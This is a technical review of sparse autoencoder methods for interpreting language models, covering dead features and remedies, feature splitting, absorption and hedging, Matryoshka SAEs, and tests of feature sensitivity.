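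Training revives some dead features. In synthetic data with γ = 20, features that had positive scores but ranked too low came back within about 200,000 steps, as the leading features' scores shrank. Features with permanently negative scores came back only as c approached the average activation, and none came back when c was frozen. When γ was 30 or more, c had moved only 50% to 70% of the way to the average activation after 2 million steps, and 75% to 90% of features were still dead.

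Outliers convincingly explain feature death in the protein models, but they can't explain all of it in language models. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with no dead features on every language model they tried, and γ for GPT-2 is below 1. Yet Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead features on GPT-2 small when they trained 2 million features at *k* = 32 without remedies. Gao and colleagues' standard recipe already starts c near the centre of the activations, which should remove the effect of outliers. At that width and *k*, the average feature can fire only about once per 60,000 tokens, so extreme width and sparsity are the more likely cause.

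### Feature starvation

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute dead features to similar decoder directions. If several directions are nearly parallel and the SAE uses an L1 penalty, a tiny change in an activation can switch its lowest-loss sparse code from one feature to another. An encoder with one linear layer and a ReLU can't reproduce these jumps. Some features end up with negative scores on every input and then receive no gradient.

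They measure the instability with a quantity that increases as active and inactive features overlap more, and as the smallest eigenvalue of the active features' matrix of dot products gets smaller. For two active features with cosine similarity *s*, that eigenvalue is 1 − *s*. If the overlap with inactive features stays the same, raising the similarity from 0.5 to 0.99 makes the code 50 times as sensitive by this measure.

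The proposed AEN-SAE adds a penalty on the squared feature values, which makes the best code change more smoothly. It also gives each feature its own L1 weight. In synthetic data with highly similar true features, 97.7% of a TopK SAE's features were dead at *k* = 16, compared with 40.9% of the AEN-SAE's. Results on two language models were less one-sided.

| Model and width | Target L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, AEN-SAE | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, AEN-SAE |
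|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, 4,096 features | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 68% | 63% |
| Pythia 70M, 4,096 features | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 76% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 131,072 features | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 58% | 40% |

The comparison puts TopK at a disadvantage, because Chaudhry and colleagues trained every SAE without a revival method, and TopK SAEs normally use one. The theory also concerns L1 penalties, which TopK SAEs don't have, so the high death rates in TopK support it only indirectly. The AEN-SAE's L1 weights are largest for the least active features, which by itself should kill rare features. To prevent this, Chaudhry and colleagues delay the individual weights until features have had time to develop.

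On Llama, the AEN-SAE had about 72,000 alive features, compared with about 26,000 for the TopK SAE, but it explained much less of the variance. More alive features do not guarantee better reconstruction when the SAE type also changes.

### Keeping features alive

The oldest remedy for dead features is resampling. At intervals during training, Bricken and colleagues gave dead features new weights that pointed towards inputs the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues resampled four times in their ReLU SAEs for GPT-2 small and ended up with no more dead features than in their TopK SAEs. But most features in Bricken and colleagues' very wide SAEs still ended up dead, as Anthropic noted in its *Circuits Updates* (2024).

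Ghost gradients replace these sudden resets with a continuous signal. The training code computes an additional reconstruction from the dead features alone and uses its error to update them. AuxK, which Gao and colleagues introduced for TopK SAEs, works in a similar way. It takes the error that the active features leave, e = x − x̂, and reconstructs it with the highest-scoring dead features, usually 512 of them. If ê is that reconstruction, the loss becomes

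‖x − x̂‖² + α ‖e − ê‖²

with α usually 1/32. The second term gives dead features a gradient towards whatever the rest of the dictionary is missing, at a cost of about 10% more compute.

Gao and colleagues combined AuxK with tied initialisation, in which each feature's encoder weights start out parallel to its decoder direction but can diverge during training. At the start, each feature therefore responds most strongly to the activations it can best reconstruct. On GPT-2 small, these two changes accounted for most of the drop from 90% dead features. In the 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, only 7% of features were dead.

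A low share of dead features after training with AuxK partly reflects the training rule. A feature that hasn't fired for 10 million tokens receives updates until it fires again, so Gao and colleagues treat one firing per 10 million tokens as an approximate minimum rate. A count that uses the same window will therefore show nearly all features as alive, although some may fire barely often enough to qualify.

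AuxK also gives no gradient to a dead feature with a negative score, because it applies a ReLU to the dead features' scores. Simon and colleagues found that AuxK mainly stops more features' scores from falling below zero during training and does little for features that started there. They instead start c at the geometric median of the activations (the point with the smallest total distance to the data). On one layer of ESM3, a protein model, about 75% of features were dead at the end of ordinary training and about 25% with AuxK. With this starting point, the share stayed near zero.

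Centring also improved concept coverage in that model more than extra width did. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known biological concepts were accurately detected by at least one feature. The count was 61 for an uncentred SAE with 2,048 features, 73 for an uncentred one with 8,192, and 100 for a centred one with 2,048. A high dead share is therefore a reason to compute γ and try centring before training a larger dictionary.

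Centring fails to prevent dead features when nearly all the variation in the activations lies along a few directions. In Evo1, a genomic model, 4 of 4,096 directions held 99% of the variance, and about 58% of features were still dead after training with centring. When the activations were rescaled so that every direction varied equally, no features were dead at initialisation.

### How rare a concept a dictionary can cover

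In 2024, before these remedies were common, Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It counted a feature as dead if the feature never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Width | Dead share | Alive features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million |

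The last step multiplied width by eight but alive features by only a little over four. Gao and colleagues cited the 12 million figure as an example of the problem their training changes were meant to solve.

Anthropic then looked for features for individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each name occurs in text. More common concepts were more likely to have a feature. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive features. For the widest dictionary, this frequency was about one token in 12 million. If the pattern holds, a dictionary would need about a billion alive features to have an even chance of including a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

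This rule of thumb ties coverage to the number of alive features instead of to width. The evidence for it comes from one model and one training recipe, and covers only concepts with an unambiguous one-word name. It may not hold for abstract concepts, whose frequency is hard to measure.

The share of dead features in the widest dictionary may also be too high. A feature that fires once per 12 million tokens on average has a 43% chance of not firing in 10 million tokens, so some of the features Anthropic counted as dead were probably just rare.

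### Reporting the share and the count

Huang and colleagues' two Gemma-2-9B SAEs, both with *k* = 64, show how the share and number of alive features can give opposite impressions. The figures are averages over three training runs at each width.

| | Width 16,384 | Width 65,536 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive coverage | 76.4% | 51.5% | −24.9 points |
| Alive features | about 12,500 | about 33,800 | 2.7 times as many |
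| Dead features | about 3,900 | about 31,800 | 8.2 times as many |
| Reconstruction error | 1.440 | 1.339 | −7% |

Almost half of the wider SAE's dictionary is dead, but it still has 21,000 more alive features than the narrower one. The widening added 49,000 dictionary entries, more than two for each additional alive feature. The share of features that are alive measures how efficiently the SAE uses its dictionary, and the count gives the number of candidate features a researcher can study. A report needs both, because either alone can mislead, along with the rule for deciding which features are alive and the size of the evaluation set.

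The average alive feature fires on at most 0.51% of inputs in the narrow SAE and at most 0.19% in the wide one.

Some of the features may be dead because training was short. Both SAEs were trained on 10 million tokens, and wider SAEs usually need more tokens to converge. AuxK with its usual window would hardly have helped, because it acts on a feature only after the feature has gone 10 million tokens without activating. Longer training might therefore raise the wider SAE's alive coverage above 51.5%.

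The share of alive features does not always fall as dictionaries grow. In the SAEs that Huang and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose from 78.8% at width 6,144 to 86.8% at width 24,576. On GPT-2 it fell only from 98.8% to 96.7% when width quadrupled. In both cases *k* also rose from 32 to 128, so the larger dictionary could use four times as many features per input. By contrast, the Gemma SAEs kept *k* at 64 as width grew. The models also differ, so these figures do not isolate the effect of *k*, but they are a reason to check *k* before attributing dead features to width.

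### What an alive feature may still lack

An alive count treats a feature that fires once the same as one that fires on every other token. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, measure how evenly an SAE uses its alive features. If pᵢ is feature *i*'s share of the total activation, the measure is

utilisation = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / number of alive features

Four features with equal shares score 1. If one feature has a 97% share and the others have 1% each, the score is 0.30, so the dictionary is about as varied as one with 1.2 equally used features. Chaudhry and colleagues found this kind of strong concentration in a TopK SAE for Pythia 70M with *k* = 128. Only 12% of its features were dead, but the most active tenth accounted for 86% of the total activation. Some imbalance is natural because concepts differ greatly in frequency, so the measure is more useful for comparing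 SAEs on the same text than as a target.

Alive features can also be near-duplicates. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports the usable atom fraction, the share of features ("atoms") that are neither dead nor duplicated. Features count as duplicates if their decoder directions are highly similar. The measure accompanies the paper's method, ConSDL, which aims to make dictionaries more repeatable across training runs.

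A stripped-down version of ConSDL, with a dictionary of 12,288 features for the image model CLIP, had no dead features, so its alive coverage was 100%. But 9,270 of the features were duplicates, which left a usable fraction of only 0.25. The full version had one duplicate and a usable fraction of 1.00, and the six established types of SAE that Choi and colleagues tested had an average usable fraction of about 0.95. Duplication on this scale is therefore unusual, but counting alive features would not detect it.

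The fraction depends on how similar two directions must be to count as duplicates. Choi and colleagues describe a group of ConSDL features for beer bottles, including one for bottle necks and one for bubbles, with pairwise similarities of about 0.5. These features responded to overlapping but different sets of images, so treating them as duplicates would discard useful distinctions. Neighbouring features that each cover part of a continuous concept pose the same difficulty at higher similarities. A report should state the threshold and, ideally, give the fraction at several values.

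Finally, an alive feature may track nothing of interest. Bricken and colleagues could interpret almost none of their ultra-rare features, yet each one that fired even once would pass the evaluation-set rule. Activation outliers switch on some other features for every input. These features are alive by any rule, but their activity carries no information about the text. A histogram of firing frequencies will show both groups, but it won't identify features that fire at an ordinary rate on an arbitrary mixture of inputs. Finding those requires looking at what the features respond to.

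## Checking for split, absorbed and mixed concepts

Widening a dictionary adds features for new concepts, but it also changes features for concepts the narrower dictionary already covered. Some split into more specific features, and others stop firing on inputs where their concept is present. Reconstruction error and alive counts don't reveal either change.

### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023 after comparing dictionaries of different sizes. In one of their examples, recounted in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), a single feature in a small dictionary responded to base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three features in its place, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask)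 reports a similar split on GPT-2. A 768-feature SAE had one feature for weekdays, while a 49,152-feature SAE had separate features for individual days. The weekday direction seemed to lie close to the average of the day directions.

A split adds useful detail if the specific features are easy to find and together cover everything the general one did. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe such a split in a Gemma Scope SAE, which had one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L". They saw no real problem with this split, because either grouping could be more useful, depending on the context.

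Splitting a general feature into specific ones is a loss when the general concept is the one that matters. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks, although the language model may rely on the general category. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) explains that each specific feature's decoder direction then includes the general direction. But a researcher studying punctuation no longer has a single feature to examine or switch off.

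To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues train a classifier to recognise a known concept from the value of one SAE feature, then two, and so on. They compare F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases detected). If adding a feature raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count that feature as part of a split. For the letter L, the second feature raised F1 by about 0.08 and each later one by less than 0.01. Splits were more common in SAEs with a lower L0.

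### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice than a clean split because the general feature remains. It still fires on most examples of its concept, but on some a more specific feature fires instead. The Arabic feature that missed several instances of the prefix "al-" may be an example.

The sparsity objective creates the problem whenever one concept implies another. Suppose a parent concept with direction *p* is present on 25% of inputs. A child concept with direction *q* is present on 5% of inputs, always with the parent, just as the word "short" always comes with the concept "starts with S". *p* and *q* are orthogonal unit vectors. An SAE with two features can represent these concepts in two ways.

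| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | *p* and *q* | *p* and *q* + *p* |
| Code when only the parent is present | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Code when both are present | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Reconstruction when both are present | *p* + *q* | *p* + *q* |
| Average number of active features | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both versions reconstruct every input perfectly, but when the child is present, the absorbed version has one active feature instead of two. The parent feature does not activate on those inputs because its encoder direction has become *p* − *q*, which gives *p* + *q* a score of zero.

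Training can reach full absorption gradually. Chanin and colleagues consider an encoder direction of *p* − δ*q* for the parent feature and a decoder direction of *q* + δ*p* for the child feature, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). Reconstruction is exact at every δ, but the L1 penalty on inputs with both concepts is 2 − δ, so each step towards absorption lowers the loss. In their proof, the child feature's decoder column can grow longer than one. If training fixes all columns at length one, the child feature must fire more strongly, but full absorption still lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.41, rather than to 1.

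A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty for absorption to reduce, but absorption frees one of its *k* places for another feature, which can lower the reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 synthetic true features.

Choosing the correct width doesn't prevent absorption. In a simple simulation, an SAE with four features recovered four true features perfectly when they occurred independently. When the second occurred only alongside the first, the SAE absorbed the first into its feature for the second, but still recovered the other two perfectly.

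Absorption can also be partial, so a feature can lose much of its activity on some inputs before it misses any completely. When the parent's strength varied from input to input, its feature still fired alongside the child's, but at 0.22 instead of 1. It stopped firing when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75.

### The first-letter test

Finding absorption in a real model requires a concept whose presence in each input is known. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word, which is easy to check and which Gemma-2-2B can usually name. They gave the model a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at the new word. For each letter, they trained a probe, a linear classifier on the full activation, and compared it with the SAE feature whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's.

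None of the Gemma Scope SAEs tested, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 features, matched the probes at identifying a word's first letter. At low L0, the first-letter features were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while at high L0 they caught more words but also fired on many wrong ones. The average F1 score was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, though the best L0 differed between letters.

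One SAE had a feature that looked like a good detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", but a feature for variants of that word did. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the S feature's. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

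Setting the "short" feature to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S, and no other feature had a comparable effect. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the "short" feature, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model was using the absorbed S direction to spell the word.

Their absorption rate extends this test to all 26 letters:

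1. Find the feature, or group of split features, that represents the letter.
2. Collect the words on which none of these features fires although the probe classifies the word correctly.
3. For each of these words, or a random 200 if there are more, estimate how much setting each active feature to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter over the average of the others.
4. Count a case of absorption if the feature with the largest effect leads the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
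5. Divide the number of cases by the number of words the probe classifies correctly.

Suppose the probe recognises 1,000 words starting with S, the S feature misses 150 of them, and 90 of those pass step 4. The absorption rate is then 9%, while the feature's miss rate is 15%. Chanin and colleagues think the absorption rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out words where two features share the absorbed direction and words where the main feature still fires weakly.

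Every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested showed absorption, including L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on other small models. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. Features in wider SAEs were also less useful for changing the model's behaviour. When the researchers switched off the feature for a word's first letter and switched on the one for another letter, the model was more likely to give the new letter with the 16,000-feature SAEs than with the 65,000-feature ones.

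First letters form an unusually strict hierarchy, since every word has exactly one, so rates for other concepts may be lower. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it answers, and changes at the original word have little effect.

A newer version of the score omits the intervention, so it can run at any layer. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts full absorption when the main features are inactive and a single other feature supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe. A second score measures partial absorption, and the test also covers families of concepts beyond spelling. Without the intervention, the evidence is weaker, because a feature can supply the probe's direction without the model using it.

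An inactive feature is therefore poor evidence that a concept is absent, as Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn. Anyone using a feature as a detector should collect examples where the concept is present but the feature is inactive, and check which other features activate on them.

### Mixing in a dictionary that is too narrow

Absorption gets worse with width, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few features tends to mix correlated concepts.

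Take the same parent and child, but give the SAE only one feature. If its direction is exactly the parent's, the SAE misses the child on 5% of inputs and has an average squared error of 0.05. If the direction tilts towards the child by an angle θ, and the encoder and decoder share it, the average error becomes

0.20 sin²θ + 0.05 (1 − sin 2θ)

The first term comes from inputs with only the parent and the second from inputs with both concepts. The total is smallest, at 0.038, when the angle is about 13°. The best single feature therefore mixes the two concepts, with about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. Chanin and colleagues found about the same proportion when they trained an SAE on these data.

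Absorption requires one concept to imply another. Hedging, like the mixing caused by too low an L0, requires only that the concepts be correlated, positively or negatively. A strong L1 penalty prevented hedging when the correlation was weak and positive, but not when it was negative or when one concept implied the other.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training it. They also trained the original SAE for the same number of extra tokens. If an old feature's decoder direction contained part of a concept that now has its own feature, it should lose that part. The score is the average change in the old decoder directions along the new features, minus the change along 64 random directions. Absorption shouldn't affect the score, because it changes the parent feature's encoder direction but not its decoder direction.

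One test added a single feature, which responded to stylesheet links in web pages. The old feature that lost most of this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links. This fits the explanation well, but the score could also reflect tiling, because a new feature on a continuous concept may shift its neighbours.

On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse at widths of 4,096 and below. It fell steeply as width grew but was still above zero at 65,536, the widest SAE tested. Gemma Scope SAEs with only 16,000 features show absorption, so SAEs in some range of widths have both faults. Chanin and colleagues expect hedging in nearly all SAEs for language models, because even very wide ones miss concepts.

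A strong sparsity penalty can also erase specific features. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when it becomes cheaper to represent a family such as apple, banana and pear with one shared "fruit" feature. Suppose *m* members of the family are present and each has a component of size α that the shared direction misses. With a penalty of λ per active feature, separate features cost *m*λ, while the shared feature costs λ plus an error of *m*α². The shared feature is cheaper when

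λ > α² m / (m − 1)

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.50 with two members present and 0.31 with five. The formula predicted the change to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings that Zhang and colleagues tested. They also call this merging "absorption", but here the specific features disappear, whereas in the first-letter test the general feature develops gaps. Absorption results from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

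### Sorting new features from variants

SAE stitching estimates how much of a wider dictionary is new. Leask and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between each feature's decoder direction in the larger SAE and every decoder direction in the smaller one. A feature counts as novel if its highest similarity is below a threshold, which they set at 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope. Otherwise it counts as a variant of a feature in the smaller SAE.

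Adding each feature to the smaller SAE and measuring the change in reconstruction error tests this sorting. A novel feature should lower the error by supplying missing information, while a variant should raise it because the reconstruction would then include the same information twice. Bussmann and Leask report the results of adding features from a 1,536-feature SAE for GPT-2 to one with 768 features.

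| | Number of features | Adding it lowers the error | Adding it raises the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Variant | 879 | 281 | 598 |

The similarity rule correctly predicts whether the error rises or falls for 80% of features. It is much more accurate for novel features than for variants, because almost a third of variants lower the error when the rule predicts they will raise it. In this pair, 43% of the wider SAE's features were novel, although Bussmann and Leask say the share is generally about 35%. They also call the threshold somewhat arbitrary.

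Absorption may explain some of the misplaced variants. In the parent-and-child example, the absorbing feature points along *p* + *q*, so its similarity with the parent is 0.71. It would count as a variant under the rule even if the smaller dictionary had no feature for the child.

One clearly new feature responded to the phrase "make sure". Its closest counterpart in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only 0.35 and responded to words such as "suggest" and "note". When "make sure" was present, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, about twice the rise in the larger SAE's error.

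Adding all 657 novel features lowered the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, about half of the difference between the two SAEs. Some of this gain comes from having more active features per input. Variants have to be swapped in rather than added. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of features above the similarity threshold, then replaced each linked group from the smaller SAE with its counterpart from the larger one, which lowered L0 on average. They repeated the additions and swaps to go from 768 features to 12,288 through three intermediate sizes.

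Bussmann and Leask also combined novel features from several SAEs and retrained the decoder. One combination, with about 40,000 features, reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE with 98,304. But these combinations had a much higher L0 (110 against 44 for a pair with 10,000 to 12,000 features), so the comparison doesn't show that they are better dictionaries.

### Whether a large dictionary's features are basic units

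Some variants resembled several of the smaller SAE's features at once, which suggested that they combined those features. Sparsity can explain this too. Representing three colours and three shapes separately takes six features, with two active for each coloured shape. A dictionary with nine features can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one needs to be active at a time.

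To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are another SAE's decoder directions. They reconstructed the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE from a dictionary of 2,304 meta-features, with about four active for each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

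The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. A language model was also given descriptions of the meta-features active for one SAE feature and had to pick that feature's description out of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and replacing their directions with the closest ones from that SAE made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. So the features of a large SAE seem to be built partly from those of a small one.

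Leask and colleagues use both experiments to argue against canonical units, a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. Stitching shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, and the meta-SAE shows that many features in large ones can be broken down. They conclude that no single width yields the canonical set, and recommend trying several widths for each task.

The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that features in larger ones combine simpler concepts. The meta-SAE left 45% of the variance unexplained, which could include whatever is specific to Einstein. The language model could also represent Einstein as a separate concept even though he is German and a scientist. The experiments covered only two models and no dictionaries with millions of features, so they make a canonical width unlikely but don't rule it out. The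 paper's practical advice holds either way, because neither method identifies the right width for a task.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The main proposed remedy trains several dictionary sizes inside one SAE. In a Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, the smallest dictionary consists of the first features in the list, the next size adds more, and the largest contains them all. Each has to reconstruct the activation on its own. The loss is

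Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + α L_aux

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features and L_aux is the AuxK term that revives dead features. For Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

In the parent-and-child example, suppose the inner dictionary contains only the parent feature. If the two concepts have separate features, the inner dictionary fails to reconstruct only the child concept, which appears on 5% of inputs, so its average error is 0.05. Under absorption, the parent feature is inactive on those inputs, so the inner dictionary reconstructs neither concept and its error doubles to 0.10. Absorption therefore makes the inner dictionary worse, even though it still benefits the larger one.

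The measured effect on first letters was large. The table compares SAEs with an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE's features also overlapped less: a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in its decoder directions, compared with 55% for a BatchTopK SAE. As width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost all of the benchmark's measures, while other types often got worse.

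Bussmann and colleagues also show the effect in a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-feature SAE had a feature for female words, including names. In an ordinary 1,000-feature SAE, the corresponding feature did not fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own features. A 25,000-feature Matryoshka SAE also had specific features for both names, but its general feature still fired on them.

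Matryoshka SAEs have slightly higher reconstruction error and, with five dictionary sizes, take about 50% longer to train. At larger L0 values, they degraded the language model's predictions no more than other SAE types did. They had no clear advantage on models trained on board games, and at high L0 they did slightly worse.

The absorption figures may make the method look somewhat better than it is. An L0 of 40 is far below the value of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found suitable for the same model, and low L0 makes absorption worse in ordinary SAEs. First letters are also common concepts, so they are likely to appear in one of the smaller dictionaries. The nested loss does not protect a rare general concept in the same way if it first appears in the largest dictionary together with its children.

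A more basic criticism is that the inner dictionaries are narrow SAEs, so they hedge. In the example, tilting the parent feature towards the child lowers the inner error from 0.05 to 0.038, and the nested loss directly rewards this reduction. The smallest Gemma-2-2B dictionary has 2,048 features, which is in the range where *Feature Hedging* found the most mixing. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs trade absorption for hedging.

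One proposed correction reduces the weight of the smaller dictionaries in the loss. Absorption subtracts some of the child feature's direction from the parent feature's encoder direction, while hedging adds some, so the right weight can make the two effects roughly cancel. In a synthetic test with one parent feature and three child features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary recovered the true features almost perfectly.

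On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues gave each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This gave better results than equal weights or an ordinary SAE on several measures, including splitting, and kept absorption low. On one test of removing unwanted concepts, heavier weights on the smaller dictionaries worked better, a result the researchers could not explain. Bussmann and colleagues had also given the smaller dictionaries less weight, using a different scheme, and found that absorption got worse. The weights therefore need tuning, and Chanin and colleagues show that a single weight can't always balance absorption and mixing for every feature.

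## Testing whether a feature fires again on the same meaning

The first-letter test only works when researchers already know which inputs contain the concept, and for most features in a large dictionary they don't. They can instead have a language model write new texts with the same meaning as those on which a feature fired, then count how often the feature fires again.

### Sensitivity, specificity and explanation scores

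*Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering* (Turner, Jermyn and Batson, 2024) separates two properties of a feature that is supposed to track a concept. Specificity is the probability that the concept is present when the feature fires, and sensitivity is the probability that the feature fires when the concept is present. These correspond to precision and recall in the first-letter test.

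Suppose 1,000 passages in a corpus discuss neuroscience. A feature fires on 100 passages, and 95 of those are about neuroscience. Its specificity is 95%, but its sensitivity is 9.5%. People usually interpret a feature by reading passages on which it fires, so they would see that 95 of the 100 are about neuroscience but see none of the 905 neuroscience passages on which it failed to fire. High sensitivity alone is not enough either, because a feature that fires on every input has a sensitivity of 100%.

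Turner and colleagues measured the sensitivity of features that Anthropic had presented as examples from Claude 3 Sonnet. They had a newer Claude model rate 160,000 short snippets from 0 to 10 for relevance to each feature's concept. The features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions did not fire on most snippets rated 9 or 10. For example, the brain-sciences feature did not fire anywhere in a passage about proteins that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue.

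This could mean that the feature misses inputs it should respond to, or that "brain sciences" is too broad a name for what it tracks. Other features covered some of the missed snippets, including one that fired close to the word "brain", which is some evidence for the second explanation.

Scores for automatic explanations also depend on a description, which a language model writes from examples on which the feature fires. A second model uses this short description to predict whether the feature fires on other texts, and the score measures how good those predictions are. If the texts on which the feature doesn't fire are sampled at random, few will contain the concept, so the test will include few of the feature's misses. A feature's explanation can therefore score well even if the feature has low sensitivity.

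*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in explanation scores to choices in the scoring pipeline. Its experiments varied the model that writes the description and the description's maximum length, among other things.

Two newer tests avoid descriptions and start from the feature's own activating texts. Write Aᵢ(x) = 1 if feature *i* is active on text *x*, and let x′ be a new text with the same meaning or trigger. The sensitivity of feature *i* is then

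Sᵢ = the average of P[Aᵢ(x′) = 1] over texts x with Aᵢ(x) = 1

The tests differ mainly in how they produce x′.

### Writing similar texts

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, have a language model imitate a set of examples:

1. Run the model and SAE on 2 million tokens of text. Where the feature fires, save a snippet with the 10 tokens before and after.
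2. Choose 15 snippets, made up of the 10 with the strongest activations and 5 sampled with a preference for stronger ones.
3. Exclude the feature if it has fewer than 15 snippets, or if it fires on fewer than 90% of them when they are run without the surrounding text.
4. Show the 15 snippets to GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, with the firing tokens marked. Ask for new texts that keep what the snippets share and vary in the ways they vary.
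5. Run 10 of these new texts through the model and SAE. The sensitivity score is the share on which the feature fires.

The prompt doesn't describe the feature. In early trials, adding an automatic description made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the descriptions were often too general.

### Paraphrasing the source text

Huang and colleagues keep each text's meaning and change its wording:

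1. Have GPT-4o rewrite each source text with different words and sentence structure, at a similar length. Check by hand that the meaning is the same.
2. Run the source and the paraphrase through GPT-2, using at most 64 tokens of each. Average the layer 8 activations over the tokens to get one vector per text.
3. Encode both vectors with the SAE and list the active features.
4. For each feature active on the source, record whether it is also active on the paraphrase.
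5. Average the results separately for rare features (active on 0.5% to 5% of a separate sample of activations), medium ones (5% to 50%) and common ones (50% or more).

Most of their results come from a validation collection of 148 pairs. A second, held-out collection has 1,712 pairs from texts they did not use to choose their training methods.

### Scoring one feature by hand

For example, a hypothetical feature fires on mentions of watermelons. In the test with newly written texts, it fires on eight out of ten, including a sorbet recipe and a report of an eating contest, so its score is 0.8.

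In the paraphrase test, suppose the feature is active on four source texts, each with two paraphrases.

| Source text | Paraphrases on which the feature is active | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a rare variety | 2 of 2 | 1.0 |
| Food cravings in pregnancy | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Harvest report | 2 of 2 | 1.0 |
| Picnic invitation | 0 of 2 | 0.0 |

The score is the average share, 0.625. It excludes source texts on which the feature was inactive, even if the feature fires on their paraphrases.

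Both scores are rough. With ten texts, a feature whose true sensitivity is 0.8 has a 12% chance of scoring 0.6 or less and an 11% chance of a perfect score. An average over hundreds of features varies much less, so the tests are better suited to comparing SAEs than to judging a single feature. A single feature that matters warrants at least 100 texts, which reduces the standard error at a true sensitivity of 0.8 from 0.13 to 0.04.

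### Lower average sensitivity in wider SAEs

Tian and colleagues tested 29 Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs with 65,000 features had average sensitivities between 0.92 and 0.94, while those with a million features had averages between 0.85 and 0.87. Features in the larger SAEs therefore missed 13–15% of matching texts on average, about twice the 6–8% missed in the smaller ones. Among SAEs with the same number of features, those with a higher L0 had slightly higher sensitivity.

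Wider SAEs have rarer features, but this does not fully explain their lower sensitivity. When features were weighted so that every SAE had the same distribution of firing frequencies, sensitivity still fell with width and rose with L0.

They also tested seven types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 and an L0 near 80. Wider SAEs had lower sensitivity in every type, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption. Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity, but this result suggests that it is not the only one. ReLU SAEs did worst on Gemma and were among the worst on Pythia. The results were too noisy to rank the other types.

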